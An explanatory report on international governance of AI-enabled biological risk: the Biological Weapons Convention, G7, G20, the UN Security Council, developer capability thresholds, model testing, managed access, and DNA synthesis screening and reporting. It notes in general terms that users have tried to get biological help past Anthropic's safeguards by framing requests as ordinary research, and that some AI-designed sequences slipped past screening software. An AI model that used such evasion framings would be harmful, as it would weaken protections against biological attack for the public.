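# International governance of AI-enabled biological risk: the Biological Weapons Convention, the G7, the G20 and new multi-stakeholder forums

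## What is AI-enabled biological risk, and why take it to international forums?

AI-enabled biological risk is the added chance of deliberate or accidental biological harm that comes from using AI. People could make biological weapons, and laboratories could leak pathogens, before language models existed, so the term covers only the difference AI makes to who can attempt something dangerous, how quickly they can do it, and how often they succeed. The same capabilities help scientists find drugs and vaccines, which makes the risk harder to regulate. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who pointed out that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

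No international body is clearly responsible for this risk. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans developing, making, holding and transferring biological weapons, but its drafters did not have AI in mind. The G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies, can discuss almost any subject but cannot make binding rules. The matter reached the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control of AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure".

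### Two kinds of model

General-purpose language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, answer questions, write code and plan work in any field. The fear is that they give uplift to people with little training. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to complete a task, compared with working without AI but with textbooks and a search engine. A model that only repeats what those sources contain therefore gives very little uplift.

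Biological AI tools are models trained on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins or genomes. They mainly extend what experts can do. A novice would gain little from them, because using them requires knowing what to ask for and having a laboratory to test the answer. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between help with biological knowledge and AI-enabled biological design, and lists cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation as further causes of the wider threat.

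The distinction matters for policy because the two kinds of model reach users differently. The leading language models mostly run on their developers' computers, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Many biological AI tools come from universities and research institutes that publish them for anyone to download. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Steph Guerra, lead author of an August 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, says that open biological tools and datasets concern her more than the proprietary ones held by drug companies.

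The distinction between language models and biological design tools is also becoming less clear. Guerra's team has been studying how AI agents, language models that carry out many steps on their own, could help people with less expertise do biological design. In the week of the RAND report, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an early step in making a drug.

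### What the laboratory trial found

The strongest public evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received only safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus that does not cause disease. The staff who assessed the results did not know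 who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. No single task showed a significant difference either, though growing cells came close, at 68.8% with AI against 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The AI group did get further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn bench work by watching it.

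These results don't rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The trial did not test newer models. It ended in August 2025, and participants relied mostly on models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which their makers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be appropriate as an estimate of worst-case risk, or of what happens when someone connects a model to specialist tools or an automated laboratory. The result could also overstate the risk, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so participants skipped obstacles that a real attacker would meet. The trial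 tested beginners, so it does not show how much AI helps a trained biologist.

### What a developer concludes about its newer models

Much of the public evidence on the models of late 2026 consists of developers' judgements about their own products. Anthropic's judgements are detailed enough to examine. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explains both in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document on testing and risk that a developer publishes with a model).

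A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

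According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic finds it hard to say with confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, so it applies the matching safeguards as a precaution. This precaution about newer models does not contradict the Boston trial, in which Hong and colleagues measured an average effect of older models on roughly the people CB-1 describes.

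The judgement is harder for CB-2. In June 2026 Anthropic called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1 it asked outside experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. In another exercise, teams with AI help planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and graders could not reliably distinguish the general microbiologists' plans from those of teams that included plant disease specialists. This second result is some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion that the model cannot replace scarce expertise. Anthropic based that conclusion on other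 weaknesses, including a shortage of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

In November, Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the test teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan in the virus-related exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents closely, agreed with the conclusion, but he asked what number would have crossed the threshold and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raised a related concern about how heavily the decision depends on exercises with human experts. These are fair objections. Without a number,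 the company decides for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold, and governments cannot easily compare thresholds between companies.

### Designed viruses and physical barriers

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that biological AI models trained on genomes had generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and the models' developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. The work also required a skilled team, a well-studied virus to start from, and a laboratory to test the designs. It is an advance in what experts can design, but it provides little evidence about what a beginner could do.

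Experts disagree about the overall risk. Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Bill Gates has warned that AI crossed several this year, including the capability for a biological attack. Raj Panjabi's *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) discusses that warning and distinguishes design from production. A person with a written protocol still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and AI has not removed those barriers.

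In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one in which the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. Ordinary scientists also write grant applications, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that sophisticated actors exploit this kind of ambiguity. The company first released its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked.

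### Why go to international forums at all?

The case for international action is that the risks cross borders. A developer can filter requests to a biological AI tool on its own servers, but no one can filter requests once a user in another country has downloaded the tool. Made-to-order DNA travels by post, so if suppliers in one country check their orders (synthesis screening), a buyer with bad intentions will order from a supplier elsewhere that does not. Outbreaks also spread between countries. Panjabi recalls that the White House Situation Room called him in 2023 over just two bird flu infections in a single family in rural Cambodia.

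Strict countries can also lose out, because safeguards impose costs on their own companies and laboratories, while the protection is limited by the laxest supplier an attacker can reach. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others to act. A common standard would weaken that reason. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, proposed something close to this to the Security Council when he said that the UK would seek a single set of global standards for AI during its G20 presidency in 2027.

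However, it is governments and companies that inspect laboratories and close accounts, not international forums. The few developers that make the most capable language models can also act quickly. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between late April and early July 2026, whereas BWC members review their treaty about every five years. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic already offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access. The United States could adopt all of Panjabi's own remedies without a treaty. These are independent testing before release, ways to trace AI-designed sequences, and wider screening of DNA orders.

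National action can be quick, but nothing guarantees that it will be. Panjabi notes that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January, and that the accord President Trump and leading AI companies signed in October is voluntary. On balance, national rules and company safeguards will provide most of the protection. International forums have a narrower role. They can agree on shared definitions of dangerous capability, press countries that lag, and help those without the money or laboratories to comply.

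### The forums, and what consensus means

The table lists the main candidates. The Global Partnership is a G7-led group that funds projects against weapons of mass destruction. In a multi-stakeholder forum, companies, scientists and civil society take part alongside governments or instead of them.

| Forum | Members | Legal force | How it decides | Secretariat | Can companies take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
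| BWC | Nearly 190 countries (states parties) | The treaty binds its parties | Consensus, in practice | A small support unit in Geneva | As guests, with no say in decisions |
| G7 | Seven countries, plus the EU | None; political commitments | Consensus | None; the presidency rotates yearly | By invitation |
| Global Partnership | 31 members | None; members choose what to fund | Consensus | None permanent; the G7 presidency chairs | By invitation |
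| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None; political commitments | Consensus | None; the presidency rotates yearly | Through a business group, or by invitation |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, five of them permanent | Can bind all UN members | Nine votes and no veto by a permanent member | The UN Secretariat | By invitation, to brief members |
| Multi-stakeholder forums | Companies, scientists, civil society, sometimes governments | None; voluntary commitments | Varies | Varies; often a non-profit host | Yes |

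Consensus means that the chair adopts a text without a vote if no participant objects. This is slightly easier to reach than a unanimous vote, because a government that dislikes a paragraph only has to keep quiet, not endorse it. But any single participant can stop a decision, so participants tend to draft texts that the most reluctant government will tolerate.

A larger membership makes this worse. Suppose each participant had a 99% chance of accepting a given proposal, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them would accept it is about 93% for seven countries, 81% for the G20's 21 members, and only 15% for 190 countries. Real governments bargain and move in blocs, so these figures are only an illustration, but they help explain why a proposal that the G7 accepts easily can stall for years in the BWC.

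When members block a joint text, the chair of the G7 or G20 can publish a summary in its own name, which commits nobody else. A British presidency may have to settle for that in 2027 if the United States still holds the position that Kratsios took in September. A multi-stakeholder forum can avoid the problem by working only with those who want to join, but it has no power over those who don't.

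## What would governments be asked to agree to?

Proposals for reducing AI-enabled biological risk mostly involve five safeguards: testing models before release, limiting who can use the most capable biological AI tools, restricting a small amount of sensitive data, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and reporting incidents. Each applies at a different stage in developing a pathogen, so an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by another. Steph Guerra, whose RAND report sets out nine measures, told Owens that the threat requires a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches".

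Some of these safeguards are more ready for an international agreement than others. Synthesis screening has a published technical standard and national policies that other countries can copy. For safeguards on sensitive data, governments would first have to agree on which data count as sensitive.

### Testing models before release

Before the public can use a new model, its developer or a government institute measures how much biological uplift it gives. The cheapest test is a list of questions. Models now do very well on these. In June 2026, the signatories of an open letter on DNA screening wrote that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. But the Boston trial suggests that a model can answer such questions well without enabling many beginners to complete the laboratory work. Evaluators therefore also ask experts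 to try to get dangerous help from the model, and occasionally run a laboratory trial.

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so requiring one for every model release would be unworkable. Governments could more realistically ask for question-based tests and expert exercises on every leading model, plus an occasional laboratory trial to check whether these cheaper tests predict laboratory results.

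The duty would fall on the few companies that build the most capable models and on public institutes with the skills to check their work. Britain has had such an institute, now called the AI Security Institute, since 2023. According to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), US President Trump signed an order in June that asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to their models but does not require them to seek approval. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the same month that third-party testing should be mandatory.

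Most countries have no institute of this kind and will have to rely on somebody else's results. An agreement would help them if it set common tests and a common scale, so that a "high" rating meant the same thing for every company's model. Governments would also have to decide how much to share. A full account of what a model got right could help an attacker, so the testing institutes would probably publish their methods and overall findings and share the dangerous details only with each other.

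### Managed access to biological AI tools

Managed access means giving a capable model or sensitive data only to users who meet set conditions. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, checks each user's identity, workplace and purpose, and logs how they use it. Access to Anthropic's Mythos models already works roughly this way.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is a larger example. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in computing and model credits. Both companies also promise trusted access to their models, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will open its biological models to the lab. The lab will start by working on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, so managed access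 here gives defenders strong models as well as restricting others' use of them.

Managed access is harder to arrange for tools built at universities. A research group that now uploads its model and moves on would have to run servers and vet applicants for years, and few groups have the staff. Funders could pay for this and make it a condition of their grants. Vetting also takes users time, and the burden is greatest for scientists at institutions that foreign reviewers don't recognize.

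Under an international agreement, countries could recognize each other's vetting of users and agree on which tools are capable enough to require it. Without agreement on which tools to restrict, a group that restricts its own may only send users to a similar one that someone else has published.

### Controls on a narrow set of data

Biological AI tools learn from data, so another approach is to restrict access to the most dangerous data. Proposals usually cover results that link changes in a virus to how easily it spreads or how badly it harms people, and would leave almost everything else open. Guerra told Owens that she favours big new projects to produce the data that medicine needs, with tiers of access that reserve the datasets most open to misuse for "legitimate scientists".

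Databases, journals and funders would have to run the tiers. The Star reports that the British government is also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large genome datasets. A longer list could seriously hinder science, since researchers need to share virus data within days during an outbreak.

International action makes sense because the main public sequence databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange their contents daily, so a restriction at one of them would achieve little by itself. Controls also work much better on unpublished data, because no agreement can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

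### Synthesis screening, from order to record

Most laboratories buy their synthetic DNA from specialist companies. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the purchase properly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* counts this among the events that exposed the weakness in vetting. Large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily. A screened order goes through five steps.

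1. **Order.** The customer sends the supplier a genetic sequence. Under both British and American guidance, customers should say at this point if the order includes a "sequence of concern", meaning a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and explain why they need it.
2. **Sequence check.** Software compares the order with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. The new US policy applies this to orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code.
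3. **Customer check.** The supplier verifies the identity of every customer. If the software has flagged the order, the supplier also checks that the customer is a legitimate user and that the planned use makes sense. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* found this two-level approach in the international standard, the British guidance, the 2024 US rules and the consortium's protocol.
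4. **Decision.** The supplier ships the order, asks for more information or refuses. A flag often has an innocent explanation, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need sequences from dangerous pathogens.
5. **Record.** The supplier keeps the order and the customer's details, for at least eight years under the US policy. Investigators can then trace a threat back to its source even if no single order looked suspicious.

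Checking customers takes more human judgement than running the screening software, but it is not expensive. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking legitimacy, although it also names cost as a major reason so few suppliers screen. Some AI-designed sequences have got past screening software because they differ from the known sequences in its databases. The software's developers responded with updates that catch most of them.

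Benchtop synthesisers complicate screening because they print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The US policy requires these machines to refuse any job that an approved screening service has not authorised. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the rule applies only to new machines, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace old ones (Wang, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

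### The international standard and the law in late 2026

ISO 20688-2, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2024, is the nearest thing to a global rule. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes it as the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening synthesis orders. It covers gene fragments, genes and whole genomes. A companion standard, ISO 20688-1, covers the production and quality of shorter pieces, up to about 250 bases. Governments that adopted ISO 20688-2 as their common rule would therefore still have to agree on how to handle short orders, which the US policy covers from 50 nucleotides upward. The standard is voluntary, but a forum could ask its members to write it into their laws or public purchasing rules.

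**United States.** On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy to replace a 2024 framework under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. As Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan explain in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who takes federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening services, including by posing as an attacker. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

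It does not cover privately funded buyers. That gap is large, since *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate version, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would have the Commerce Department write binding regulations, but as of mid-November neither bill had become law. California is considering its own screening law, Assembly Bill 1864. In The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, one signatory of the June letter credits the state for acting but warns that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules.

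The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that suppliers should ask customers to update their information every 18 months and, for some regulated organisms, to prove that they may legally obtain the sequence. In August 2026 The Star reported that ministers were weighing a law, possibly an amendment to existing legislation, that would require customers to be checked and suspicious requests to be reported to the authorities.

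**European Union.** The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. Most of it aims to make European biotechnology more competitive, but the Commission also says it should address divergent or absent national rules on screening. The Parliament and the member states must both approve it. Health ministers held their first policy debate on the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. Until it passes, national laws apply, and they differ a good deal. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives the example of France, which added synthetic DNA and RNA to its list of controlled pathogens and toxins without telling suppliers how to screen orders.

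**China.** The Chinese position is the least clear of the four. The Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, makes buyers of listed equipment and biological materials register their purchases so that the authorities can trace them, and it bars individuals from buying them. These rules do not require every supplier to screen every order, and public documents do not make clear whether Chinese regulators expect that in practice. Some Chinese suppliers may first face a screening requirement under foreign law. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article, points out that the Senate bill would apply to every company selling to American customers, wherever it is based. The bill would not affect suppliers that sell only in China or to third countries.

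### How one supplier can weaken the rest

Suppose ten suppliers sell DNA to the whole world. Nine screen perfectly, and the tenth, in a country with no rules, does not screen at all. A buyer who knows which supplier does not screen can get the DNA every time, and the other nine suppliers' spending on screening gives no protection against that buyer.

Now suppose the buyer has to guess which suppliers don't screen. The first order fails nine times out of ten. If nothing happens after a refusal, the buyer can try three different suppliers and raise the chance of success to roughly 30%. If the supplier calls the police after refusing an order, the buyer may not get a second attempt. Real suppliers screen imperfectly and vary greatly in size, but the example shows that protection depends on how many suppliers screen, whether outsiders can tell which ones do not, and whether a refusal has consequences.

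*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) includes the first two in its goals for 2030. Under these goals, more than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and policies would leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor could not easily identify a lax supplier. If exactly 80% of suppliers screened, a random guess in the example would still succeed one time in five.

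The new US policy partly conflicts with the second goal. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Honest laboratories need this list to know where they may buy, but it also makes it easier to identify suppliers that might not be screening. The problem would shrink if nearly every supplier in every major market were on the list, which is a good argument for agreeing on one international standard.

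### Reporting incidents and warning signs

Laboratories, DNA suppliers and AI companies each see warning signs that others cannot, such as an accident, a refused order or a user who repeatedly asks for help with something dangerous. A reporting system sends these to an authority that can compare them. Under the US policy, screening services will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they cannot resolve. A separate US policy of July 2026 covers the research itself. The director of the National Institutes of Health says in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) that researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for evaluating and reporting on high-risk work.

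AI companies mostly choose for themselves what to disclose, as Anthropic did with its five misuse cases in September. An agreement could set a common list of events that they must report and a deadline for reporting them.

The main drawbacks are that reporting takes staff time, reduces customers' privacy and can produce false alarms. Companies may also report less if they expect bad publicity, so many would want confidentiality. But if reports stay inside one country, a buyer refused by a British supplier can try one in Asia that doesn't know about the refusal. An agreement would need little more than a named contact in each government and a shared form, which makes this one of the less demanding items on the list.

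### Burden, open models and weak evidence

Wang reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the US policy but said it would greatly increase the workload of biosafety officers, and that Drew Endy of Stanford doubted NIST would get the money for its new duties. Supporters reply that screening costs little relative to the harm it could prevent. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a UK analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent, and they note that suppliers can now use free screening software. Any such ratio depends on guesses about how often attacks would happen and how much damage they would do, so it deserves less weight than the low cost per order. Hovde and colleagues also argue that a uniform rule would help responsible companies, which now compete against rivals that don't pay for screening.

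Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem because managed access and filters both fail once the files are public. Testing can still help if it happens before release, when the developer can still decide to withhold the model. Developers can also leave dangerous data out of training, as the makers of the virus-designing models in the previous section did, though a skilled user might later retrain the model on some of it. Synthesis screening is least affected by open weights because it does not depend on which model, if any, produced the design.

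Nobody can count the attacks that screening has prevented, and the evidence that AI makes attacks more likely is also incomplete. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a June open letter containing the year's broadest industry call for stronger safeguards, describes the evidence about present-day threats as "genuinely mixed". It asks Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, executives of DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience, and Sayash Kapoor, a researcher known for his scepticism about AI hype. They argue that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, since scientists and governments recognised the danger decades ago.

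That reply is convincing for screening, but the letter proposes no duties for the AI companies whose leaders signed it. The new duties would fall on DNA suppliers, the larger of which already screen, and on machine manufacturers. The letter is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would accept binding tests of their models or controls on who may use them.

Gronvall raised a different doubt when she told reporters that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch. She said governments should also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. The other ways to alter DNA limit what screening can achieve, but screening would still stop some of the people who might attempt an attack. Governments can at least measure how well it works. Monrad and colleagues propose that by 2030, 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic test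 orders. If NIST and its counterparts abroad ran the same tests and compared the results, they would have much better evidence than anyone has now.

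## What does the Biological Weapons Convention already require?

The BWC already bans governments from making biological weapons with AI, because the ban depends on what an agent is for, not how it was made. The treaty is much less clear about AI models, the companies that build them and private people who misuse them. It opened for signature in 1972, has 15 articles and does not mention computers. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 states parties. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025.

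At Review Conferences, states parties also adopt "additional understandings" on how to interpret or carry out the articles. Under general treaty law, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of what its parties later agreed about its meaning, even if they did not amend the text. States parties last agreed a review of every article in 2016, and the Arms Control Association reported that the final document essentially repeated the 2011 one. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a policy brief from the Geneva research centre GCSP, reports that allegations of weapons-related research by some states prevented a new article-by-article review in 2022. States parties have therefore not updated these understandings since language models came into wide use.

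### A ban based on purpose

Under Article I, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It does not list forbidden pathogens, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, provided it keeps no more than that purpose justifies.

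The ban applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". In the United Nations' *Final Document* of the 1996 Review Conference, states parties confirmed that this includes artificially created agents and their components. In the United Nations' *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011), they agreed that Article I applies to developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields of science. The ban therefore covers a virus designed with AI in the same way as one found in nature. The parties also agree that using a biological weapon violates Article I, even though the article doesn't list use among the banned acts.

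The convention is harder to apply at the design stage, because Article I bans development but does not mention research, and states parties have never agreed where research ends and development begins. If a military institute used a biological AI tool to design a thousand variants of a virus but made none of them, its government could say that it was predicting threats to prepare vaccines, and that computer files are not biological agents. Other governments could reply that designing the variants was already an early step in developing a weapon. AI makes this old dispute more important because more of the work can now be done before anyone handles a pathogen.

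Two papers written for a competition for young biosecurity researchers disagree about whether the definition still works. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that a definition based on purpose already covers AI-designed pathogens, and that the weak point is proving intent. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) argues that technology is outpacing the definition and creating an "accountability vacuum", and proposes adding cyber-biological threats and harm to infrastructure. *The INTENT Framework* has the better argument on AI-designed pathogens, because a longer definition would not make intent easier to prove. An amendment would also bind only the countries that accepted it, so parties could end up with different obligations.

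### Is a model "equipment" or "assistance"?

Article I covers only equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, such as a sprayer built to spread them. Ordinary language models and biological AI tools do not fit that description, and neither do their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Software that a weapons programme wrote to plan an attack would come closer, but states parties have never decided whether software can count as equipment.

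Article III bans the transfer of anything prohibited by Article I "to any recipient whatsoever". Publishing a model is a prohibited transfer only if the model is itself a prohibited item. But Article III also bans helping any state, group of states or international organisation "in any way" to make or acquire biological weapons. A government that knowingly gave another country's biological weapons programme access to a capable model would almost certainly breach this ban, whether or not the model counted as equipment.

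Article III is less clear about cases where the government does not know how someone will use the model, because it does not specify how much a helper must know. Under the general rules on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for helping another break international law only if it knows the circumstances. If the same test applies here, releasing a model to everyone is not assistance merely because a weapons programme might download it. The phrase "in any way" in Article III can be read more strictly, but that reading could also cover textbooks and microscopes. It would then be difficult to reconcile with Article X, which protects the exchange of equipment and information for peaceful purposes.

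Another dispute concerns help to terrorists, because Article III's ban on assistance names states and international organisations but not private groups. In 2011, states parties reaffirmed that the article is comprehensive enough to cover any recipient, including those below the national level. This supports a broad reading, but a government could object that "recipient" belongs to the ban on transfers, not the ban on assistance.

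National export controls deal with software more directly. Many countries base theirs on lists from the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) notes that the growth of biotechnology has increased the volume of transfers these controls cover, particularly of software and technology. A government could therefore require a licence before a company sends a restricted biological AI tool abroad. But the Australia Group's controls exempt information in the public domain, so they would probably also exempt most open-weight models, which managed access cannot protect either.

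### Does Article IV require governments to regulate AI developers?

Article IV requires each state party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making and possession of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Governments must therefore outlaw making a biological weapon, and a general ban covers offenders whether or not they use AI. In 2011, states parties also called on each other to adopt criminal laws, to secure pathogens in laboratories and during transport, and, where their constitutions allow, to apply their laws to their own citizens and companies abroad.

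The argument that Article IV also requires rules for AI developers depends on the words "prevent" and "necessary". Punishing an attacker afterwards does not prevent the attack, and the necessary measures change with technology. If a government's testers found that a model could guide an untrained person through making a known weapon, the government would struggle to defend leaving that model open to everyone.

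However, Article IV lets each country choose its measures through its own constitutional processes. It requires countries to prevent weapons but does not require them to regulate every tool that might contribute to one. The understandings of 2011 do not mention testing models, managed access or synthesis screening. The United Nations' *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have states parties consider "national circumstances" when they develop measures against the misuse of biology arising from emerging technologies. That wording is mild, and states parties had still not adopted the draft by early December 2026.

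Article IV is best read as requiring governments to take AI seriously as a route to biological weapons and to act when the danger is clear, without prescribing any particular safeguard. If two governments saw the same test results, one could restrict the model while the other did nothing, and both could claim to comply. States parties could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing on examples of necessary measures for AI, as they did for laboratories in 2011.

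### When a private user misuses a model

Suppose a student in country A makes a biological weapon using a model from a company in country B and DNA from a supplier in country C. The BWC binds only states, so the student has not violated it. Country A would have to prosecute under its own law. It would be responsible for the student's act only if the student had acted on its instructions or under its direction or control, but it could still be in breach of Article IV if it had never outlawed biological weapons.

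The duties of B and C are less clear. Article IV concerns weapons made on a country's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, and the student made this one in A. So B and C may have the weakest explicit duty to stop the student, even though they are best placed to do so by regulating the developer and the supplier.

UN Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, partly fills this gap. It binds every UN member, including those outside the BWC. Governments must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must adopt and enforce laws against making, acquiring or using these weapons. Those laws must also cover attempts, assistance and financing, so B and C should be able to prosecute anyone who knowingly helped the student.

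The resolution also requires domestic controls over "related materials", including secure storage, border checks and export controls. Its definition of these materials comes closer to covering AI than anything in the BWC, because it includes technology that could be used to design a weapon. But the technology must also fall under a relevant treaty or arrangement or appear on a national control list. A government could add a biological AI tool to its own list, but the resolution does not require this.

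Compliance is uneven. Smith and colleagues report that 185 of the 193 UN members have submitted the required first report, but only 124 have provided additional information and 38 have submitted action plans. These figures, from a 2022 UN review, measure paperwork, not whether the laws work. INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, an analysis from the US National Defense University, points out that the resolution depends on each country building its own legal and regulatory capacity and is not a framework for governing laboratories.

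### Complaints and help for victims

Under Article V, states parties commit to consulting one another and cooperating to solve problems. If that fails, Article VI lets any of them submit a complaint to the Security Council, with all possible evidence. The others must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

Russia used both articles in 2022 to make allegations about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. A formal consultative meeting that September ended without agreement. In November the Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation by three votes to two, with ten abstentions. The votes against came from the United States, Britain and France, any of which could have vetoed the proposal if it had won enough support. Russia could likewise veto an investigation of itself. The veto matters because, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026),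 the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the treaty, while Russia accuses the United States. No party has used its right to withdraw, which requires three months' notice.

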